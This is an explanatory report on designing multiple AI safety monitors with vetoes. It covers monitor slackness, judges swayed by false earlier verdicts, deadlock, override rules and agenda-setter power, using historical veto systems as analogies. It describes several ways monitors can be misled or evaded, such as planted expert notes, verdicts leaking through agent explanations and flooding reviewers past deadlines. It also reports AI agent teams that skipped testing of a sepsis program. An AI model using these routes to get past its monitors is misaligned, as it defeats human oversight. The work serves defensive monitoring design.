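There is little direct evidence that AI monitors become less careful because others hold a veto. The closest test is in Sidot's *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026), where an AI verifier blocked a harmful change 41% of the time when told it was the only control and 30% when told it was one of several. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

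Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested models that solve problems instead of judging actions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a log. The prompt always included a wrong answer, and the background text came from three datasets. Telling the models that an auditor would correct any errors changed accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

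Accuracy fell much more often when the prompt included a claim that two or more auditors had already agreed on the wrong answer. With two auditors and text from software projects, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23%. Gemini's fell to 59% in its worst cases, while Claude's never fell. The auditors were imaginary, so the study measured how models respond to claims about other checkers, not how real monitors behave in a group.

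#### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Better evidence of diffused responsibility comes from AI agents that build things together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a set limit. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

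Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model in the study, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those built by a single agent. For two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients or to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap across the five models. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the same three differences accounted for much less of the gap across models.

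Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised the safety of the whole system. Giving one agent responsibility for overall safety and authority to change any part of the program worked better. The most reliable arrangement also gave the whole team a written safety specification.

Unlike these agents, a monitor is assigned to check. But when each monitor checks only one aspect of an action, it may be no monitor's job to catch a harm outside those aspects, such as a duplicate payment. At least one monitor should therefore have instructions to judge the whole action.

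#### Groups that work less well for other reasons

A group can perform poorly even if its members aren't slacking. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that as groups grow, output per member falls faster in AI debates than in human groups. It explicitly does not claim that AI agents loaf as people do. The agents' answers were highly correlated, at 0.56 to 0.85 compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in the human groups, so additional agents mostly repeated others' work.

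It is also unknown whether AI monitors reason like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether a model with given preferences will vote insincerely to get a result it prefers. A monitor faces a different problem, because it has to infer from the other monitors' verdicts whether an action is safe.

#### Monitors that see an earlier verdict

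Evidence that an earlier verdict sways AI judges is much stronger. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an agent had completed its task. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the dataset.

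The judges often found the right evidence, reached the correct conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the expert. This happened in 75% of the cases where the note misled Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those where it misled Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the judge investigating about as thoroughly as before. A note that named a reviewer without giving a verdict had about as little effect as irrelevant text of the same length. This suggests that seeing a verdict harms a judge's accuracy more than knowing that another reviewer exists.

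False claims of failure usually misled the judges more than false claims of success. Under a mutual veto, an early mistaken objection could therefore persuade other monitors to object too, making the mistake look well supported.

Seeing an earlier score, even without any reasons for it, can change a model's judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts, sometimes after showing them a random low score labelled as an earlier rating of the work. When shown the low score, seven of the models gave lower scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a classification task from industry, showing the models a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of their correct judgments to that label and prevented 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made.

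### Remedies

#### Hide the other verdicts

The simplest protection is to run the monitors separately and record each verdict before any monitor can see another's. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an AI system that looks for illicit cryptocurrency transactions, uses this kind of "blind-first" arrangement. It changes the system's structure because earlier research had found that instructions to ignore a number often fail. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise found that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall shift in scores.

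Instructions worked better for Brown and colleagues. Adding a one-line instruction to the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Information from other monitors can be useful, so hiding all of it permanently may be wasteful.

A designer can keep some of the benefit by sharing evidence after the blind verdicts are on record. For example, if one monitor finds that an account number has changed, the system can show the others both numbers without revealing the objection. Monitors that approved the action can then change their verdicts. An objection should stand until a separate procedure resolves it, because a monitor that could withdraw its objection after seeing two approvals would be in the same position as the juror.

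Verdicts can also leak through the agent. If the agent claims in its explanation that finance has already approved a payment, the system should remove that claim or check it against finance's records. Retries can leak verdicts too. When an agent submits a revised action, a note such as "second attempt, previously refused" may bias the monitors against it. The system can instead count refusals separately, so that a persistent attacker still triggers an alarm.

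#### Score each monitor on its own verdicts

If developers reward monitors only for the group's result, they recreate the juror's incentive. Training monitors this way also teaches them very little. In the running example, a monitor's verdict on a bad action changes the outcome only if the other two both miss it, which happens for one bad action in a hundred, or one in every 100,000 actions the agent proposes.

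Scoring each monitor's verdict against the correct answer removes its reason to hide a doubt, because its score no longer depends on what the other monitors do. The penalties for wrong approvals and wrong blocks should reflect the harm each causes the company. Human reviewers should likewise sign for what they personally checked, not for the final decision.

#### Plant actions with known answers

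Real bad actions are too rare to show quickly whether a monitor has become careless, so a designer can mix known bad actions into the ordinary work, blocked from running even if every monitor approves them. With 200 planted actions, a monitor that misses 10% should miss about 20. If it hid objections like the strategic monitors in the example, it would miss about 45.

The planted actions should resemble real ones and include some harmless ones. Each monitor needs its own score, because a group that stops every harmful planted action may still contain a monitor that misses half of them.

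The same method can measure slackness directly. The designer gives a monitor the planted actions twice, with instructions that first describe it as the only check and then mention the other monitors, and compares the miss rates. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 700 bad actions under each set of instructions, far more than most published tests have used.

Planted errors can also reveal that a reviewer was never very attentive. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) collected nearly 10,000 AI reviews of scientific papers containing 145 planted errors. Under ordinary instructions, the two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the work roughly doubled the number they found. Both models are old, but the added instruction is easy to test on any monitor.

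### Signs of slackness in the records

An auditor can look for slackness in ordinary logs if they record each monitor's verdict, its reasons, the evidence it opened and anything it could see about the other verdicts. Several patterns deserve attention:

- A monitor objects less often after the company adds another monitor, although the agent's work hasn't changed.
- A monitor that rules second almost never disagrees with the one before it. If the monitors in the example erred independently, the second would object to about 5% of the actions that the first had approved. If they shared half their false alarms, it would object to about 2.6%.
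- The reasons for an approval mention another check instead of the evidence, or describe a serious problem and then approve the action anyway.
- A monitor stops opening files or records that it used to consult.

None of these is proof, because objections may become rarer when the agent improves, and monitors may agree because they share a weakness. Kohli found that a panel of nine AI judges that could not copy one another was right on 72.0% of questions in one dataset, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. To distinguish copying from shared errors, the auditor can replay the same actions with the other monitors' verdicts hidden. If the monitor now objects more often, those verdicts were probably influencing it.

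A long investigation doesn't prove that a monitor was careful either. Among the Claude judges that Brown and colleagues tested, longer investigations were more likely to end with the judge giving in to the false note. Auditors should therefore compare what a monitor found with what it decided, rather than rely on how long it investigated.

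## Preventing and resolving deadlock

Even independent, attentive monitors can collectively veto every proposal. This is *deadlock* if some of those proposals would have been better than the default.

### Six evaluators that rejected everything

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the bank Grupo Santander observed complete deadlock in their experiment for *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Six AI evaluators judged six designs for a Byzantine consensus protocol, which lets a network of computers agree on a result even if some are faulty or hostile. All six designs had already met four fixed requirements. Each tolerated faults in just under a third of the computers, limited the number of messages, came with proofs that it worked, and had an explanation of at most 500 words.

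Three evaluators used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three used GPT-4. Each had its own speciality, such as proofs, costs or simplicity. Each evaluator used a questionnaire to score every design from 0 to 1, accepted or vetoed it, and listed any concrete objections. The researchers then applied four rules to the same designs.

| Rule | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| All six evaluators must accept | 0 of 6 |
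| The average score must reach 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Objection rule, first version | 2 of 6 |
| Objection rule, revised version | 3 of 6 |

The veto rule accepted nothing because the evaluators' specialities conflicted. Evaluators that focused on proofs objected to efficient designs, and others objected to the computing and communication costs of designs with clear proofs. Evaluators that valued simplicity found designs with new mechanisms too complicated. Fixing one of these problems could easily have caused another.

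Six specialists can between them reject every design even if none of them is especially strict. If each accepted half of all designs for unrelated reasons, only one design in 64 would satisfy all six, and a set of six designs would have a 91% chance of being rejected entirely. If each accepted 80%, the chance of rejecting all six designs would still be 16%.

The evaluators wrote the objection rule after the deadlock. It discards a design if another scores at least as high with every evaluator and higher with at least one. It also discards any design that an evaluator scores too far below its favourite. The remaining designs need enough support in one of a limited number of rounds, and the required support falls each round. An evaluator can still block a design, but now only by naming a specific defect that others can check, such as a missing case in a proof. The objection stands until that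 evaluator withdraws it or accepts a rebuttal.

The revised version changed only the rule's numerical settings. Five of the six evaluators approved the change, and only four had to. Letting monitors loosen their own rule is risky, because they could keep loosening it until everything passes. The researchers therefore had outsiders check each change against fixed principles and kept the old version in case the new one failed.

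#### What a single run can show

The experiment shows that conflicting specialities can cause deadlock, but not how often they do. Even if the six designs were a random sample, accepting none of them would be consistent with a true acceptance rate as high as 39%. The improvement from two to three is a single design. Because the objection rule has several parts, it is also unclear which part broke the deadlock.

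The researchers counted how many designs were accepted, not how many decisions were correct. Some vetoes may have been based on real flaws and others on flaws that did not exist. Accepting all six designs is therefore no evidence that averaging gives better decisions.

Newer models would probably report fewer nonexistent flaws. But a design with longer proofs may cost more to run, and better judgment doesn't remove that conflict. A designer can avoid much of it by letting monitors veto only violations of fixed requirements and using scores for preferences such as cost, as Besanson recommends. All six designs would have passed under such a rule.

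### Whether AI agents can talk their way to agreement

A mutual veto always gives an answer, even if the answer is no. If the monitors instead have to discuss a proposal until they agree, they may never finish.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested AI agents on a very easy agreement task. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer a particular number. In each round, the agents saw one another's proposals, made new ones and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the agents had chosen the same number, which had to be some agent's starting number.

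Only 41.6% of runs succeeded, even though no agent was trying to cause trouble. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Most failed runs ran out of time, and agents rarely settled on an invalid number. Success collapsed when even one saboteur was added to eight honest agents.

Suspicion also made agreement harder. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention saboteurs, but in only 59.1% when they warned that there might be some. Monitors need to be suspicious, so this is a problem for any design that relies on them reaching agreement. However, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B are both small and much weaker than the best current models.

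The players in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) are more like veto players, because each prefers a different colour and the group has to agree on one. Success rates varied greatly between models, and most open-source models reached agreement less often than people do. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups of language models can fail to agree even when so few members are faulty that a suitable algorithm would guarantee agreement. These failures are a good reason to have an ordinary program combine the monitors' verdicts instead of asking the monitors to negotiate.

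Agreement can also be temporary. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes stable agreement from answers that coincide in one round and diverge in the next. A system that keeps asking until every monitor approves might therefore act on a coincidence. For example, if three monitors each missed 10% of bad actions, and their verdicts were independent of each other and of earlier rounds, they would unanimously approve 0.1% of bad actions when asked once and about 1% when asked up to ten times.

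If monitors do discuss a proposal, the system should limit the number of rounds and specify what happens at the end. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes two models that assess whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis. They exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach the limit, and the program then returns a final verdict. This structure guarantees that the models never get stuck waiting for each other's messages, but a model may still fail to answer, so the system also needs a time limit for each reply.

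### The liberum veto

A famous deadlocked parliament was the Sejm of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. From the mid-17th century, any deputy could end a session by calling out "I do not allow!" This also cancelled every law the session had already passed, because the Sejm treated them as a single whole.

The rule came from the principle that all nobles were equal. Each deputy represented a regional assembly of nobles, and outvoting even one region seemed to violate that equality.

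The veto was milder at first. In 1611, for example, objections struck down some laws while others passed. Deputies also often persuaded or frightened an objector into giving way. In 1652 a deputy vetoed the extension of a session beyond its legal time limit. In 1669 another broke up a session before it finished its work, and in 1688 the Sejm dissolved before it had elected a speaker.

About 150 sessions met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these failures to the liberum veto. Such failures became much more common over time. Under Augustus II, who died in 1733, 8 of 18 sessions passed laws, but only one session did in the next thirty years.

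Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to veto reforms that would have strengthened their neighbour. They didn't need a majority, because one willing deputy was enough. Anyone who wants to paralyse a company's agent has the same advantage under a mutual veto.

#### Getting round the veto

Polish nobles could form a *confederation*, an association for a particular purpose that made decisions by majority vote. In the 18th century, deputies sometimes turned the whole Sejm into a confederation so that the liberum veto did not apply. Reforms in the 1760s also introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters, although conservatives with foreign backing defended the veto on other questions.

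A confederated Sejm abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. But in 1793 another confederated Sejm, at Grodno, approved the second partition of the country under pressure from Russia and Prussia. The state disappeared two years later. Confederation had allowed reformers to get round bribed deputies, but it also made it easier for foreign powers to get what they wanted.

Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč also credits it with restraining the monarchy and helping to preserve religious tolerance and the rule of law while much of Europe suffered from religious wars and despotism. The veto may have done both, since it protected the nobles' liberties from the king but also blocked reform of a weak state.

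### Bosnia's confirmed veto and outside override

Bosnia and Herzegovina uses a more limited veto. The Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the Bosnian War in 1995, divided the country into Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks or Croats. Under Article V of Bosnia's constitution, three people share the presidency. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb.

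If the members can't reach consensus, two of them can adopt a decision. The third then has three days to declare that the decision would destroy a vital interest of their part of the country. The declaration goes to an assembly or a group of delegates from the objector's side. The veto blocks the decision only if two-thirds of that body confirm it within ten days.

#### A veto in July 2026

The presidency appointed a new commission to preserve national monuments, again with two foreign members. Željka Cvijanović, the presidency's Serb member, vetoed the decision, and Republika Srpska's assembly confirmed her veto by 59 votes to 2 (*Skupštine Republike Srpske*, 2026).

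Opposition parties supported the veto but asked why Cvijanović had not objected in January. Federalna's *NSRS odlučuje o vetu Željke Cvijanović i novoj kontroverznoj deklaraciji* (2026) quotes an opposition deputy who accused her of saving the issue for an election year. Fejzović's *NSRS podržala veto Željke Cvijanović, očekuje se rasplet pred Ustavnim sudom* (2026) reports that she did not oppose the presidency's decision early in the year to bring back foreign members. People also disagreed about whether the veto could apply to these appointments, and expected the constitutional court to decide.

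Unlike a Polish deputy, Cvijanović could stop only one decision and needed the support of many other politicians. But those politicians came from her own side, so their vote tested only whether they shared her objection. Asking a second copy of the same AI model to confirm a monitor's objection would be a similarly weak test of whether the objection is justified.

#### An override that got stuck

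An international official, the High Representative, can override Bosnia's politicians. Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) explains that the "Bonn powers" let this official impose laws and remove public officials. As High Representative, Christian Schmidt used these powers repeatedly, for example to change electoral rules, and political leaders in Republika Srpska criticised him for it.

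After Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, the countries and organisations that choose the High Representative could not agree on a successor. Spahic (2026), in *Europe and US clash over name*, reports that the United States insisted on Antonio Zanardi Landi. Italy supported him, but the EU side did not.

On 30 June the American diplomat Louis Crishock became acting High Representative, according to BSS's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026). Two weeks later the ambassadors still had no candidate, and Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026) reports that they were letting Crishock continue until they found one acceptable to everyone. On 2 December, Sarajevo Times' *Crishock after the PIC Session* (2026) still called Crishock the acting High Representative.

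The override also deadlocked, but the default was tolerable because someone held the office in the meantime. If the office had stayed empty, nobody could have used its powers until the United States and the EU agreed.

The Office of the High Representative may close. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) quotes the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, as saying that the EU and the United States want to close it. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) describes a proposal by Christopher Geidt, a member of the House of Lords, to appoint one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline.

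### Ways to resolve an objection

Vetoes differ in how final they are. In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can override the president's veto, but nobody can override a veto by a permanent member of the UN Security Council. A designer can make a monitor's veto less final in several ways, most of which let more bad actions through. The numbers below use the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and three monitors that err independently. Each monitor misses 10% of bad actions and blocks 5% of good ones.

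#### Veto one action or the whole batch

If each of the three monitors can veto individual actions, about 17 of every 20 harmless actions run. If the agent submits the 20 as a batch and one objection stops them all, fewer than 5% of harmless batches go through. The Polish Sejm made the same mistake when it let one deputy's objection void all the legislation passed in a session. The remedy is usually to let monitors veto single actions.

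Carrying out part of a plan may be worse than carrying out none of it. If an agent proposes to copy customer records to a new server and delete the old ones, and a monitor vetoes only the copying, the company loses the records. Actions that depend on one another should therefore pass or fail together, but unrelated actions should be reviewed separately. Monitors should also see the whole plan, since steps that look harmless individually may be harmful together.

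#### Require reasons

A specific reason for a veto, such as "the account number differs from the vendor record", is more useful than "this looks suspicious", because the agent can correct the number or a person can check it. Requiring specific reasons also prevents a monitor from blocking an action only because it would have done the task differently.

But a monitor may be right to object to an action without being able to give evidence. Suppose each monitor can give evidence for only two-thirds of its correct objections. It then misses 40% of bad actions instead of 10%, and the three together let through 0.64 bad actions instead of 0.01. Even if the evidence requirement eliminated four out of five false alarms, the monitors would still block 297 good actions. Dropping that requirement and letting an action proceed when two of the three monitors approve does better on both counts, letting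 through 0.28 bad actions and blocking 72 good ones.

An unexplained objection should therefore delay an action until someone has looked at it. The designer must also decide who judges whether a reason has been answered. If the agent judges this, it can dismiss any objection to its own work. If the objecting monitor does, as in the Santander experiment, a monitor that keeps rejecting answers can still cause deadlock.

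#### Set time limits

Without a time limit, an objection can block work indefinitely. At IBM, any department head could "non-concur" with a company-wide strategy, which sent the dispute up the hierarchy, often for months. A new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, abolished the practice in the early 1990s.

If a dispute is still unresolved at the deadline, either the objection or the action has to lapse. In Bosnia, the objection lapses if the assembly does not confirm it. If an AI system used this rule, an attacker could get a bad action through by flooding the reviewers with other work until the deadline passed. Letting the action lapse avoids this, but it isn't safe when doing nothing is harmful, as when the action is an urgent security patch.

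A deadline for raising objections needs an exception for new evidence. If a monitor approves a payment on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the supplier's account is fraudulent, it should still be able to stop the payment before the money leaves.

#### Require confirmation

Suppose an objection stops an action only if a fourth monitor, with the same error rates, also objects. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

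| Rule | Missed bad actions | Blocked good actions |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection is final | 0.01 | 1,425 |
| Every objection needs confirmation | 1.0 | 71 |
| Only a lone objection needs confirmation | 0.04 | 140 |
| Two of three monitors must approve | 0.28 | 72 |

Requiring a fourth monitor to confirm every objection gives up nearly all the safety of having three vetoes. Even if all three monitors recognise a bad action, it goes through if the fourth misses it. This rule blocks about as many good actions as requiring approval from two of three monitors, but it lets through more than three times as many bad ones.

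It works much better to have a fourth monitor review an action only when exactly one of the first three objects, and to block the action immediately when two or more object. This gives the same results as requiring three approvals out of four, but the fourth monitor has to check only about 1,350 of the 10,000 actions.

If the fourth check is a person, they will see about 5,000 good actions for every bad one, so they may stop reading carefully. Planting bad actions can test whether this has happened. The person or model that confirms a monitor's objections should also use different evidence than the monitor did.

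#### Name who may override

An administrator can usually switch a monitor off, so most systems have an override whether or not the designer planned one. A safer override is an official procedure that allows one particular action and leaves the monitors running.

An override can easily cancel the protection of a mutual veto. If a busy manager lifts 95% of objections without distinguishing valid ones from mistaken ones, 9.5 of the 10 bad actions go through on average. Adding monitors hardly helps, because the manager would lift most of their objections too.

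Attackers will also target whoever can override the monitors, just as foreign powers made use of the confederated Sejm. Some precautions reduce this risk:

- The person should not be responsible for finishing the task, and should check the facts with a source other than the agent.
- Irreversible or very expensive actions should need two people.
- Each override should expire after one use, and the system should record the reason for it.
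- A named deputy should take over when the person is away. If nobody is available, the default should apply.

Some vetoes, such as one on sending customers' passwords to an outside address, should have no override. The drawback is that a false alarm then stalls the task until the agent finds another way to do it.

### Figures that reveal deadlock

The share of actions that monitors block is a poor measure of deadlock. An agent may complete a task on its second attempt, and some proposals deserve to fail. Other figures are more useful:

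- **Tasks that end without an approved action.** This is the closest equivalent to counting Sejm sessions that passed no laws.
- **The sequence of objections to each task.** If one monitor rejects the first version and another rejects the corrected one, over and over, their requirements probably conflict and more attempts won't help.
- **Lone objections by each monitor.** A sudden rise may mean that a monitor is faulty or that someone is misleading it.
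- **The age of unresolved objections.** The auditor should also record any harm that occurs during the wait.
- **The share of actions that run through an override.** If people routinely use the emergency procedure for ordinary work, as Polish deputies came to rely on confederations, the normal rule isn't working.

People who review a sample of blocked proposals should compare each one with what happened instead. They should also record why each proposal failed, since even in Poland's parliament the veto did not cause every failed session.

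A designer can test for deadlock before deployment by giving the monitors proposals that people have already judged good. These should include different ways of doing the same task, such as a cheap one, a simple one and a very thorough one. If none of 30 such proposals passes, the true pass rate is probably below 10%, and the designer should look for conflicting requirements before adding an override.

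## Limiting the power of whoever proposes

A monitor with a veto can only choose between a proposal and the default. Whoever decides which proposals the monitors judge, the *agenda setter*, therefore has considerable power even when every monitor judges correctly. This power may not be visible in the logs, because monitors approve a mediocre proposal as readily as a good one if the default is worse than both.

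### What a proposer can get past three monitors

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the standard model of this power. It describes American communities in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. The official wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what the residents want. The residents can't propose an alternative, and if they vote no, spending goes to a level the law has set in advance.

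Romer and Rosenthal assumed a majority vote, but the same reasoning applies to a mutual veto. Take the earlier example of a bill-paying agent whose caution ranges from 0 to 10, with monitors whose ideal points are 4, 5 and 6. When the default is 2, all three accept anything from 2 to 6. A proposer who wants 9 will offer 6, while one who wants 3 will offer 3, and the monitors will accept either offer. The same monitors therefore approve different levels of caution depending on who writes the proposal.

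If the default is 0, the monitors accept anything up to 8, because even the monitor at 4 considers 8 no worse than 0. The proposer who wants 9 therefore gets 8, although none of the monitors wants a setting above 6.

| Default | What the monitors accept | Result if the proposer wants 9 | Result if the proposer wants 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 3 |
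| 4 | no change | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 to 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 9 | 3 |

When the default d is below the lowest ideal point x, the highest setting that can pass is 2x − d. Each unit by which the default worsens therefore lets an ambitious proposer push the setting one unit higher.

Defaults that are too strict have a similar effect. If the default is 7, an agent that wants a caution setting of 3 can get only 5. If the default is 10, which requires a person to approve every payment, the agent can get 3, because the monitors also dislike that default and would rather accept 3.

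A mutual veto still restrains the proposer more than a majority vote would. If the default were 2 and two approvals out of three were enough, the proposer who wants 9 could get 8, because the monitors at 5 and 6 would both accept it.

#### Evidence from Oregon's schools

Oregon provided a test of the model. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected the proposed budget often had to fall back on a very low level of spending, or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

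Romer and Rosenthal predicted that voters might be better off if officials could raise some taxes without asking them, because a no vote would then do less damage. They also warned against cutting every government programme's budget to zero unless legislators renewed it. If most people want to keep a programme, the threat of losing it could help the agency running it get a larger budget.

The same may be true of an AI agent's permissions. If its permission to pay a hospital's suppliers expires each month, the monitors may accept a renewal with much higher spending limits because the hospital can't do without supplies. It would be safer to let the agent keep paying known suppliers their usual amounts and require approval only for anything more.

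### Making several proposals in a row

Romer and Rosenthal analysed a single vote, but most agenda setters can propose more than once. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a setter who makes a series of proposals, each of which competes with whatever the group approved last. In one of their examples, voters choose among four policies, and the default is z, the setter's least favourite. These preferences for three voters fit the example:

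| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The setter first proposes y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z. The setter then proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. After three majority votes the setter gets w, although all three voters would rather have kept z.

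Looking ahead does not protect the voters. If they reject y at the start, the setter has two rounds left, enough to get from z to x. If they accept y, they end up with w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept y.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of majority voting, the setter always gets their favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. A setter who can attach payments or favours to proposals can create this condition under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto.

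Under a mutual veto, voter 1 would have blocked y and the series would have ended at z. More generally, if every monitor must prefer each change to the situation before it, no series of approved changes can leave any monitor worse off than at the start. This advantage over majority voting depends on the monitors judging every change correctly.

### When the power to refuse restrains officials

Giving one body the power to propose and another the power to refuse does not always restrain either of them. Persson, Roland and Tabellini argue in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997) that checks and balances work when the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests but must both agree on policy. Each then has a reason to stop the other from abusing its power.

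An earlier version, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), warns that a badly designed separation can harm voters by creating a "common pool" problem. If two departments can each spend from the same budget without the other's consent, each gets all the benefit of its own spending but bears only part of the cost, so both may spend too much. Dividing the power then makes matters worse because neither department can veto the other's spending.

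An AI monitor should have no stake in what the agent gains. If developers reward a monitor whenever the agent finishes a task, the monitor's interests mostly align with the agent's, which gives it a reason to approve doubtful actions. If two agents share a budget, dividing the work between them limits neither agent's power unless each needs approval to spend.

It isn't always obvious who has the power to propose. Tsebelis points out that although the American system is called presidential, Congress usually writes the laws and the president can only sign or veto them. The Clinton administration spent two years drafting a health care plan, but congressional committees changed it so much and in such contradictory ways that the project collapsed. In parliamentary systems, the government usually controls the agenda and parliament has the weaker role.

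### The European Union

In most areas of EU law, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation. The member governments vote on proposals in the Council, and the European Parliament usually votes on them too. The Council can often accept a proposal by *qualified majority*, normally 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the population. But it generally needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes. Because accepting a proposal is easier than changing it, the Commission has some of the power of Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendent.

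Each EU government has a veto on taxes, most of foreign policy and some other matters. Unanimity was once the norm for other laws too. Tsebelis credits the Single European Act, which extended majority voting in 1987, with allowing hundreds of laws to pass and the single market to be completed within five years.

#### The joint-decision trap

In 1988 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described the *joint-decision trap*. It arises when member governments take part directly in central decisions, must agree unanimously or nearly so, and keep the existing policy if they fail to agree. An outdated policy can then survive as long as one government benefits from it. Scharpf's examples included the EU's farm subsidies. The trap is hard to escape because changing the voting rule also requires unanimity.

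Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to make more policy themselves when politicians can't agree. In the EU, for example, the Court of Justice can interpret a treaty in a way most governments dislike, and they can reverse the ruling only by unanimously amending the treaty. In an AI system, the administrator who interprets an ambiguous rule might gain similar power if the monitors never agree to change the rule.

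#### Trading a veto for something else

A government can also use its veto to win concessions on another subject. In early 2026 Hungary blocked a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine. Russian oil had stopped flowing to Hungary and Slovakia through Ukraine in late January, after a Russian strike on a pumping station. On 22 April Hungary's oil company confirmed that the flow had resumed. EU ambassadors approved the loan the same day, along with new sanctions on Russia that Hungary had also blocked. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, calls the resumption the direct reason Hungary withdrew its veto on the loan. It is harder to know whether Ukraine would have restored the flow as quickly without the veto.

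PBS NewsHour's *EU approves a $106B loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) describes the approval as ending months of deadlock. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer benefits from a bad default because voters can't hold out for a better offer. Hungary could hold out, and the governments that supported the loan had more to lose from delay. A bad default therefore strengthens whichever side can better tolerate it.

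#### Changing the default on Russia's frozen assets

The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Every six months, the freeze would lapse unless all the member governments agreed to renew it, so any one of them could have released the assets by refusing.

In December 2025 the Council changed the default by using Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union instead of the rules on sanctions. Article 122 covers economic emergencies and, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, requires only a qualified majority. The Associated Press reported the decision in *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets to prevent Hungary and Slovakia from vetoing* (Cook, 2025).

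The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer of the bank's assets. The ban is to end when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The assets now stay frozen if nobody acts, so a single government can no longer release them by voting no. The Council can wind down the ban only by amending the regulation on a proposal from the Commission. The change took power from individual governments and gave some of it to the Commission. The Commission's first review is due by 31 December 2026.

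Opponents say the Council used the wrong procedure. *From Security to Economics* (2025), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the measure is mainly foreign policy and exceeds the powers that Article 122 gives the EU. The Russian central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation. One of its arguments is that the Council needed unanimity, according to O'Kane's *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). Records of the Austrian Parliament (2026) show that Hungary also brought a case.

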